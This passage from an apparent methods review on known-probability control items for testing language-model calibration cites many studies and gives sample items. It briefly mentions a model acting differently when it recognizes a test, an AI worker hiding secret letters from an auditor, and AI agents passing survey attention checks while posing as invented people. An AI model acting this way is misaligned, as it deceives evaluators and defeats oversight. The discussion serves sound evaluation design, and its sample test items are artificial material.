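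Rewriting an item can also change its correct answer without anyone noticing. If labels went missing twice as often on Brenlow's pallets, a missing label would be evidence for Brenlow, and the answer would be 60.3%. Changing the defect records to "7 of the last 10 Brenlow crates and 3 of the last 10 Ostrick crates" would make the suppliers' true rates uncertain. The answer would then be 56.0% if every rate was equally likely before the inspections, and a different starting assumption would change it again. The item has to state either the rates as facts or the starting assumption.

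#### Producing disguised items in bulk

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, built a program that writes such cases as short memos about peer review, loan defaults and secret messages between AI systems. The program draws all the facts of a case at random, applies a fixed rule to decide the outcome, and prints only some of the facts. The correct probability is

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{memo})=\frac{\text{total probability of the cases that fit the memo and end in yes}}{\text{total probability of the cases that fit the memo}},$$

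which is the same calculation as for the urns. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission, which the program draws independently of everything else.

In one memo, an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter in a 16-letter file name. The worker does this half the time, and for this type of report it puts the secret letter in position 13. Otherwise all 16 letters are random. An auditor knows that the secret letter is between a and h, and the 13th letter of the name is h. If the worker hid the letter, the chance of seeing h there was 1/8. If not, it was 1/26. The probability that the worker hid it is therefore

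$$\frac{1/8}{1/8+1/26}=\frac{26}{34}\approx 0.765.$$

Dai and colleagues prove that turning the facts into text leaves the probability unchanged if the text depends only on the facts the reader is supposed to have and the reader can recover each of those facts from it. Fixed templates satisfy both conditions. An AI asked to make the prose livelier might violate either one. It might describe Brenlow as "notoriously careless", which adds a hint, or replace "70%" with "most", which removes a number needed to work out the probability.

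These memos have a drawback as controls, though, because they leave out the rule about position 13, which the models had to work out from 25 examples with known outcomes. An answer of 76.5% is correct for someone who knows the rule, but a careful reader with only the 25 examples might reasonably give a different one. An evaluator who wants a control should put the rule in the prompt.

### Two meanings of 50%

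The correct probabilities should cover the whole scale, because two models can make the same error at one point and different errors at another. Suppose both models answer 18% when the correct answer is 10%. When the correct answer is 90%, one answers 82% and the other 98%. The first pulls its answers toward the middle, while the second adds eight points to everything.

An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, studied surveys that asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Suspiciously many people answered 50, but the excess disappeared when respondents could choose from a scale with the options printed on it. Fischhoff and De Bruin concluded that some people had used "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of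 Probability*, likewise describe people who write "50" to stand for the phrase "fifty-fifty" and don't intend it as a number. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace the underlying distinction between chance and missing knowledge back to the beginnings of probability theory.

A model that answers 50% whenever it can't work out the probability will get every fair-coin question right. A bag with equal numbers of red, blue and green balls is a better test, because the colors are equally likely but the correct answer for red is about 33%. Questions with answers such as 17% or 63% also help, since a model is unlikely to give those numbers by default.

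#### How much evidence is behind an estimate

Two correct answers of 50% can also differ in how easily new evidence should change them. Suppose a program sets a coin's chance of heads at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If all possible biases of a coin are considered equally likely before any tosses, the estimated probability that the next toss lands heads is 50% after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%.

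In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models account for this difference. They gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full sequence or as a count of heads and tails, followed by 16 new tosses. They used the answers to calculate how many new tosses the old results counted for. A model should give the 64 old tosses four times as much influence as the 16 new ones. If it gives them only twice as much, it is treating them as 32 tosses.

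When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they treated the 64 old tosses as 20 to 53 tosses if they saw the sequence and as 9 to 151 if they saw the count. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models could reason, they wrote down the old and new counts, added them up, and treated the old tosses as 58 to 67 in either form. Of three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also weighed both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the sequence.

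A control that asks for one estimate can't detect this problem, which matters if the main items ask a model to revise forecasts as news arrives. A pair of bags can. One bag holds five red and five blue balls. For the other, a program picks the number of red balls at random from 0 to 10 and adds blue ones to make ten. The chance of red on the first draw is 50% for both. Now suppose that three draws, with the ball going back each time, all come up red. The chance of red on the next draw is still 50% for the first bag, but for the second it is

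$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10}(k/10)^4}{\sum_{k=0}^{10}(k/10)^3}=\frac{25{,}333}{30{,}250}\approx 0.84.$$

A model that treats the two bags alike will get at least one of these answers wrong. The evaluator should let the model reason before answering only if it can also do so on the main items.

### Questions that only look like controls

Nobody knows the exact probability that a share price will rise tomorrow, though it seems close to 50%. Prices tend to rise over long periods, some days end with no change, and news can shift the odds for a particular company. People have also learned some tasks that researchers designed to be impossible, so a difficult task is not necessarily random.

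Past lottery draws were random, but the results are public, so the correct answer for a model that has memorized the winning numbers is 0% or 100%. Digits that merely look arbitrary have the same problem. The thousandth decimal of pi is 9, and a model may have memorized that or be able to compute it. Made-up digits are also unsuitable, because people and language models both pick some numbers more often than others. A program with a proper random number generator should choose the numbers in an item, even if an AI writes the rest.

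A flipped coin is slightly more likely to land on the side that faced up at the start. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 flips by 48 people and found that this happened 50.8% of the time. For one person, the figure was 60.1% over 2,800 flips. Heads still came up 50.0% of the time overall, because the flippers had varied the starting side at random. Most coin questions ignore this bias, and it is too small to matter for ordinary ones, but an item that mentions which side faced up at the start does not have an answer of exactly 50%.

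A bigger problem arises when the story gives the model reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Suppose a stranger calls a coin fair and then flips ten heads in a row. Someone who initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the coin had two heads should now put that chance at 51%, and the chance of another head at 75%. A model that answers 75% may therefore have a better answer than the 50% in the answer key. The item should instead describe a random number generator that produces heads or tails with equal probability.

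Frequencies from population tables are real and precise, but they may not give the probability for a particular person. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses US life tables as the true probabilities for questions about how long a person will live. But a woman of 70 is also a smoker or a nonsmoker and lives in a particular town, and each of these groups has a different death rate. Hajek discusses this difficulty, which arises whenever an event's probability changes with how one classifies it, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. These life tables also describe death rates in a single period, which may not hold for the rest of her life.

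An evaluator can avoid both objections by making the table the whole population. If the prompt states how many of 500 batteries passed a test, and a program picks one of those 500 at random, the probability that the chosen battery passed is exact and requires no assumptions about other batteries.

### Asking for a probability or for a random outcome

The earlier sampling experiments showed that a model can state a coin's chances correctly and still be unable to imitate its flips. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it described the distribution correctly when asked.

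When the prompt didn't state the chances, GPT-4o reported heads in 85% of coin flips. It gave 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and when Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models flip coins almost evenly when prompted in one language and very unevenly in another, although most did well at producing random four-digit PINs.

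Testing random outcomes also takes more work. One reply is enough to check a stated probability, but even 200 independent calls leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a fair coin. Asking for 200 flips in a single reply takes fewer calls, but the model can then use its earlier flips to balance heads and tails. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) points out that this design can't show whether a model can make independent draws.

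If the token weights are available, an evaluator can avoid sampling error by calculating the probability of each answer directly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) does this for whole numbers and includes the probability that the model stops after the last digit, because the weight on "4" would otherwise include answers such as 42. These methods are useful for simulations that depend on random choices, but they aren't necessary for controls for stated probabilities.

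### A sample set of 40 controls

A general-purpose set might look like this, with the number of items for each type and correct probability.

| Type | 0% | 1–20% | 21–40% | 41–60% | 61–80% | 81–99% | 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent chance | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Computed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
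| Disguised | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Updating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 40 |

Each disguised item is a rewritten version of a computed one and has the same correct answer, so the evaluator can measure how much the disguise adds to the error. The updating items form three pairs:

- The two bags after three red draws, with correct answers of 50% and 84%.
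- A coin with a randomly set chance of heads that has landed heads once in two tosses or 20 times in 40, and then lands tails four times in a row. The chance of heads is now 25% in the first case and 46% in the second.
- The same kind of coin after 4 heads in 64 tosses and then 8 heads in 16. One version lists the first 64 results and the other gives only the count, and the correct answer to both is 16%.

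The other types might include the following.

| Type | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent chance | A program picks one of 100 tickets at random, and 17 of the tickets win. What is the chance that it picks a winning ticket? | 17% |
| Certain answer | A box holds 12 green pens and nothing else. What is the chance that a pen taken from it is blue? | 0% |
| Computed | Six of 12 tickets win. A program picks three different tickets at random. What is the chance that at least one wins? | 90.9% |
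| Disguised | Six of a clinic's 12 nurses speak Polish. A program assigns three of the 12 at random to the Sunday shift. What is the chance that at least one of the three speaks Polish? | 90.9% |

Only two of the 40 items, a coin flip and the first bag, have a correct answer of exactly 50%. By the earlier rule for perfect records, a model that passes all 40 could still have a failure rate of about 7%, and one that passes the ten disguised items could still have a failure rate of 26% on those. An evaluator who mainly cares about long business cases should therefore write more of them and fewer questions about tickets. The 40 items don't include coin flips that test for leakage, because the evaluator scores those by the number of correct calls.

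## What language models do on items with known probabilities

A strong current model will probably correctly answer nearly all the questions about tickets, pens and coins in such a set. It may do much worse when it has to pick an outcome, when the chances are given in words, or when a question resembles a famous puzzle but has a different answer. The evidence therefore has to be sorted by what researchers asked the models to do.

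### Choosing the next word

GPT-4o's 99.7% weight on "red" comes from Lovering and colleagues' test of 12 models on about 200,000 short texts. Most of the texts included two quantities, such as 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones. For these, the researchers compared the model's weights on the two possible next words with the proportions in the text. The table converts their results for the marble texts into the average gap in percentage points.

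| Model or rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| 70% on the more common color | 11 points |
| Random weights | 19 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 28 points |
| 100% on the more common color | 33 points |
| 100% on the color named first | 50 points |

None of the 12 models did as well as the rule in the first row. Word order could also strongly affect a model's answers. When a text named purple before white, GPT-4o-mini favored purple in all 100 examples, although white was more common in half of them. When white came first, the model favored the more common color in 99 of 100.

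A follow-up, Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), tested several later models on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, always favored the more common color, which is a sensible way to guess. GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the color named first, regardless of the numbers. Many reasoning models don't provide their token weights, so the test can't be repeated on them. The test also shows little about the probabilities a model would state if asked.

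### Working out a probability

Models do far better when they have to calculate. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight models 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems with tempting wrong answers. They tested each model with and without reasoning and asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises, where nine of the 16 configurations scored above 99%. On the counterintuitive problems, average accuracy was 59%, and the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%.

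The models solved most famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when Avena and colleagues changed the story but kept the mathematical structure. The effect of familiarity may be larger than this drop, because some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle in the new story.

One problem looked like Monty Hall but had the opposite answer. Behind three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable one. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

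If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had only a 50% chance of doing so. The contestant's door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is right in the usual version. A control like this tests whether a model has read the question, since a model may be able to answer an unaltered puzzle from memory alone.

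Avena and colleagues also added a wrong opinion to the prompt. Accuracy fell by 11% relative to its earlier level when the prompt gave only a wrong answer, by 7% when it also gave a faulty argument for that answer, and by 34% when the argument was a real mistake by another model. A control item that quotes someone's opinion therefore tests deference as well as probability judgment.

The counterintuitive set has only 20 problems, so each one counts for five percentage points, but a few unlucky questions can't explain a gap this large between the two sets. Newer models may well do better than these.

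### Giving the same answer in different formats

Some recent systems, called decision models, return probabilities directly instead of writing text. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested one of them, Jev, on 92 problems with exact answers, presented in a total of 365 versions using prose, counts, ratios and tables. Porcedda gave Jev each version ten times in each of three formats and averaged the answers.

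| Answer format | Average error |
|---|---|
| Probability that a statement is true | 8 points |
| Ten-step scale from completely false to completely true | 11 points |
| Choice between "True" and "False" | 24 points |

In the third format, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability whenever the correct figure was 50% or more. Porcedda suggests that Jev has an "uncertain" state that this format leaves out. A formula based on that idea halved the average error, to 12 points, but he fitted and tested it on the same items, so it might work less well on new ones.

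An evaluator who had used only the first format for the controls would have thought Jev fairly reliable, and would have had no warning that it might be less reliable on main items in the third format. The formula turns a reported 63% into 40%, which could reverse a decision to approve a payment.

### Judging how good a guess is

In LifeEval, the test based on US life tables, a model guesses a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they have reached. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Since the tables give a chance of success for any guess, Michael and colleagues could score the guess and the confidence separately.

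Eleven models guessed ages almost equally well. Ten models' guesses would have fallen within the stated range 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. But the models' average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3. An evaluator who looked only at the guessed ages would have missed this difference.

Confidence also changed too little with difficulty. When a guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, although the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The models would have looked overconfident on a test with only hard questions and underconfident on one with only easy questions.

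The five models sold as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Some of that advantage may come from recalling the life tables. Another model, acting as judge, found strong signs of this in 22% of all answers, and in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overconfidence on hard questions remained when Michael and colleagues left out every answer with any such sign. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tables don't give any particular person's true chances.

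### Deciding how far to trust a report

An urn problem can give every probability except one, which the model has to supply. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) gave models the contents of two urns, the chance of each being chosen, and the color of one chip from the chosen urn. Another participant then drew a chip from the same urn and reported its color. The program made 80% of these reports truthful, but the models weren't told this and had to estimate the reporter's reliability.

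Suppose two urns are equally likely to be chosen, and one holds 70% red chips while the other holds 30%. If the first chip drawn is red, there is a 70% chance that the chosen urn is the mostly red one. If the participant also reports red, that chance depends on how much weight the model gives the report.

| Assumed reliability of the report | Chance of the mostly red urn |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
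| 80% | 79% |
| 100% | 84% |

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the models' estimates of a report's reliability varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 50%, which would make the report uninformative, in 73% of sessions. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly answered either 50% or 100%. Claude Opus 5 never answered 50% and averaged about 90%. The prompt did not rule out any of these answers, so a control of this kind would have to state the 80% reliability.

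Arnold and colleagues varied the description of the reporter but kept the urns, chips and reports the same, so the correct effect of the reporter's race was known to be zero. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna treated reports as worthless in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the reporter as Black and 9% when it described the reporter as white.

Averages can hide this difference. The same model had an average trust of 77% for both a Black male professor and a white male professor, but it treated the Black professor's reports as worthless in 27% of sessions and the white professor's in 10%.

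Arnold and colleagues also tested telling models that a form of the Brier score would grade their trust, and the effect evidently depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, answered 50% in the first round of at least 97% of sessions, as long as it was never told whether the reports were true. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 50% much less often than it did without this information, while Opus 5 didn't change. Explaining the scoring rule to students pushed them toward 50%.

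### Checking whether answers fit together

Potash tested whether models contradict themselves. In one item, the question is whether a textile plant will close. The prompt says that such claims are true 30% of the time, and that 65% of news sources are careful and the rest careless. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also lists three sources' current reports and past records.

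In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct chance that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant closes with probability 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall probability is

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

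This is the law of total probability. If a model's own answers break it, at least one of them must be wrong.

Potash measured the size of a contradiction in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the figure that the other answers imply. If a model says 35% directly and its other answers imply 30.7%, the residual is

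$$\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}-\ln\frac{0.307}{0.693}\approx 0.20.$$

Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Close to 0% or 100%, it is a much smaller gap.

#### Numbers, words and linked claims

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which came from 95 items. The items covered news sources, machine faults, battery tests and linked claims. A linked claim is true only if all its parts are true. For example, it might be that a publisher has its offices in a certain building and publishes a certain author, who writes about certain subjects. Potash invented the names so that models couldn't rely on memory. Most kinds of item came in two versions, one that stated every probability and one that used phrases such as "usually". The table gives the average size of the residual for five of the models.

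| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, numbers | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| News sources, numbers | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Linked claims, numbers | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Machine faults, words | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| News sources, words | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.078 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
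| Linked claims, words | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.307 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

All seven models solved the numerical items about faults, sources and batteries almost exactly. There were only five shared items of each kind, but the models' answers agree so closely that more items would probably not change this result. Some models had trouble with linked claims even when every number was stated, and linked claims were harder still when put in words. Most models stayed fairly consistent on the verbal items about machine faults, so words alone weren't the main difficulty.

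Accuracy followed the same pattern. Across all models, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 log-odds when the prompt gave numbers and 0.69 when it used words. An error of 0.69 is like answering 67% when the truth is 50%. Some of the error on the verbal items comes from ambiguous wording, because Potash calculated the correct answers from hidden numbers and readers can reasonably disagree about what "usually" means. A model therefore can't work out exact answers to these items, but its answers should still be consistent with one another.

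The prompt for the battery items gave results for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked for the chance that a battery chosen at random would keep its capacity if charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the share among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. But most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line, whose batteries did much better with slow charging. The correct answer is 60.5%, which weights each line's slow-charging result by that line's share of all 300 batteries. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging.

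#### Noise and persistent contradictions

A model might contradict itself only because its answers change slightly with the question's wording. Potash therefore gave the models 60 items in three wordings each. Residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for an item would average to zero, which suggests noise, while 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 would suggest a contradiction that survives rewording.

To separate the two, he calculated the variance of the three residuals for each item and averaged it over items. Call the result $\sigma^2$. An average of three wordings still contains noise with variance $\sigma^2/3$, so he subtracted that amount:

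$$\text{persistent residual}=\sqrt{\text{mean of }\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average residual for item $i$. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the persistent residual counts as zero.

| Model | Average residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
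| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, but more of Gemini's seems to persist across wordings. Averaging answers to several wordings should therefore help GLM more, although their intervals overlap. A fixed correction wouldn't help much with the persistent part, since most models erred upward on some items and downward on others.

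Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more consistent. The two most consistent models used the fewest tokens. Potash also compared different wordings of the same item, and the wordings that led a model to reason longer didn't produce more consistent answers.

#### Contradictions as a warning of error

Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because the residual can't be larger than the combined errors of the direct and implied answers. If the residual is 0.5, those errors add up to at least 0.5. The residual doesn't show which answer is wrong, however. The implied answer was usually closer to the truth on Gemini's most inconsistent items, while the direct answer was usually closer on Haiku's.

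A small residual does not guarantee that a model's answers are accurate, because a model can be consistent and wrong. Even when the residual was at most 0.1, the models' direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. The residual is therefore more useful for detecting errors than for confirming accuracy.

Consistency checks don't need an answer key, which makes them a useful addition to known-probability items, especially for questions in ordinary language. An evaluator can ask for the chance of an interest-rate cut, the chance that inflation falls first, and the chance of a cut if it does and if it doesn't. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the first answer should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chance of each case.

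### Which controls are still informative

For current frontier models that can reason before answering, a transparent control mostly tests the answer format and the parser. If such a model appears to give 3% for the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag with 30 red balls out of 100, the cause is more likely a misread decimal than a mistaken belief. These items are still worth including because they take little effort to add and their errors are easy to trace, but a perfect score on them does little to distinguish strong models.

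Transparent controls can reveal more about small models, models with reasoning switched off, and decision models such as Jev.

Disguised controls can still separate strong models. The best candidates from Potash's test are linked claims with every number stated, where the average residual ranged from 0.012 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.376 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Problems that resemble a well-known puzzle but have a different answer are also promising. An evaluator should try disguised items on several models first, since an item that all of them answer perfectly adds little more than a coin question does. GPT-6.1 Sol is already close to perfect on the numerical linked claims, so evaluators may soon need harder items.

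### Whether controls predict calibration on main items

There is little direct evidence on whether models that do well on known-probability items are also better calibrated on questions whose true probability is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who tested the same 11 models on LifeEval and five sets of ordinary questions. The table gives the expected calibration error of four models. The last column gives a rank correlation for all 11, calculated from the published figures. It would be 1 if the models ranked in the same order on both sets and about 0 if the orders were unrelated.

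| Question set | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Rank correlation with LifeEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeEval | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 | – |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Judging whether a given answer is right | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| True-or-false trivia | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
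| Science quiz | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

All five correlations are positive, but with 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.62 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for logic puzzles does, and general ability could explain it, since stronger models may do better on both sets.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o3 were both well calibrated on LifeEval, but each was poorly calibrated on another task. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96% when it judged answers that were right only 52% of the time. GPT-o3's average confidence on the science quiz was 83%, although it got 98% right. LifeEval is a demanding test with a range of difficulties, so there is no reason to expect a few coin questions to predict calibration on other tasks any better.

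A model's results on one set of exact items don't reliably carry over to another. Claude Haiku 5.5 was almost perfectly consistent on numerical items about machine faults but not on numerical linked claims. Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on realistic memos with 25 solved examples. GPT-5.6 Terra's probabilities were the most accurate for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were the most accurate for loan defaults and secret messages.

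Giving a model more examples didn't always improve its estimates. Dai and colleagues measured how much worse a model's expected logarithmic score was than that of the exact probabilities, so 0 is perfect. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.199 without examples and 0.411 with 50. A forecaster who always gave the overall acceptance rate of 24% would have scored about 0.36. On loan defaults, examples improved the same model's estimates.

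A direct test would give many models a set of controls and a large set of forecasting questions, wait for the outcomes, and check whether errors on the controls predict miscalibration on the forecasts after accounting for general ability. If the true correlation were 0.4, the test would need nearly 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Until someone runs such a test, evaluators have no good basis for using a model's score on the controls to estimate its calibration on the main items.

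## How a model can pass the controls without being well calibrated

A model can answer every control correctly and still be badly calibrated on the main items, usually without anyone cheating. It may have calculated the probabilities given openly in the controls, which takes little judgment. It may answer 50% whenever it is unsure, remember published items, or have trained on so many similar items that the controls now measure only its skill at them. A model may also behave differently, deliberately or not, when it recognizes a test.

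### Ability, habit, memory and practice

A model can find the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag with 30 red balls out of 100 by dividing two numbers, but to forecast an interest-rate cut it has to decide which evidence matters and how much. Suppose a model gets every bag question exactly right, but the events it gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time. Its excess Brier score is zero on the controls and $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$ on those forecasts. The controls correctly show that the model can use the probability scale, but they don't test how well it weighs evidence.

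Fair-coin questions can't reveal a habit of answering 50% when unsure, because 50% is the correct answer. The habit is easy to detect with controls whose correct answers vary. If those answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a model that always answers 50% will be off by an average of 25 percentage points.

A remembered answer is harder to notice because it looks the same as a calculated one. In the two-urn question, a program picks urn A with probability 0.4, and the chance that the second ball is red is 54.3%. Changing 0.4 to 0.2 lowers that chance to 44.7%. A model that still answers 54.3% has probably seen the original question. This can happen without anyone planning it, since training data include large parts of the web.

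Changing the numbers in control items doesn't help if a model has been trained on the same type of item. A developer can generate thousands of urn questions and train a model on them, and Zhu and colleagues already use known-probability items for training. The model may get better at urn questions, but its score on them is then weak evidence about how it handles other probability problems.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with checks on whether forecasts fit together, such as whether the chances that a candidate will win and will not win add up to 100%. The researchers built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made its answers more consistent on the rules they had optimized for, but not on other rules, and didn't make its forecasts more accurate.

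Developers can fit a model to the controls without meaning to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system may exploit a benchmark's weaknesses simply because someone tried to improve its score. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best control results has fitted the prompt to the controls, even if nobody looked at the answer key.

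### AI agents that pass attention checks

Attention checks in online surveys have already become too easy for some of those who take them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that filled in online surveys as an invented person. The agent failed 0.2% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, whereas between 6.5% and 46% of people failed the checks in the studies by Oppenheimer, Hauser and their colleagues. Passing such a check is therefore no longer good evidence that a person answered the survey.

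The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, but much smaller models can pass too. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a survey with text and image questions. They ran each model 200 times, and in half of those runs they told it to answer every question before moving on. All three models passed the attention checks on both pages in every run that ended with a submitted survey. Panda and colleagues ask whether the agents passed by reasoning or by picking up signals from how the survey was built.

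Westwood also asked the agent for the capitals of US states while having it play invented people with different levels of education. It got 95.5% right when the person had a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when the person hadn't finished high school. The same model produced both scores, so its answers depended on the role as well as on which capitals the model could name. An evaluator who gives the controls and the main items different instructions may in effect be testing two different respondents.

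#### The reply to Westwood

Other researchers doubt that many AI agents are taking surveys in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 study by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Prolific's own authenticity check flagged all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and none of the 124 that people had completed. By the rule for perfect records, the true rate of either error could still be about 2.4%. The 125 AI-completed surveys came from only five systems, 25 from each, so they are weaker evidence than surveys from 125 different systems would be.

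When the researchers applied the check to about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, it flagged fewer than 1%. It flagged around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, but these were so poor that the researchers suspect old-fashioned scripted bots produced them. Chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers use the check, so nobody can verify the claims.

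Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a platform that tracks accounts and behavior over time can still catch an agent that passes one check. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's article rejected their reply. Their argument is compatible with his pass rates because it concerns the other evidence a platform can collect. An evaluator of AI models also needs evidence beyond correct answers to a few easy questions.

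### Test questions that workers learn to recognize

Companies that pay many people to label images or text online have a similar problem. They mix in gold questions, whose answers they know, to find out which workers are careful. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice and flag gold questions when the same few keep reappearing. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that workers can defeat the method by colluding.

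A small pool doesn't stay secret for long. One rule of thumb sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 images would see 20 of them. If the company draws those 20 at random from a pool of 50, five workers who compare notes will on average have seen

$$1-\left(1-\frac{20}{50}\right)^5 \approx 0.92$$

of the pool. Anyone with their list can answer the gold questions carefully and rush through the rest.

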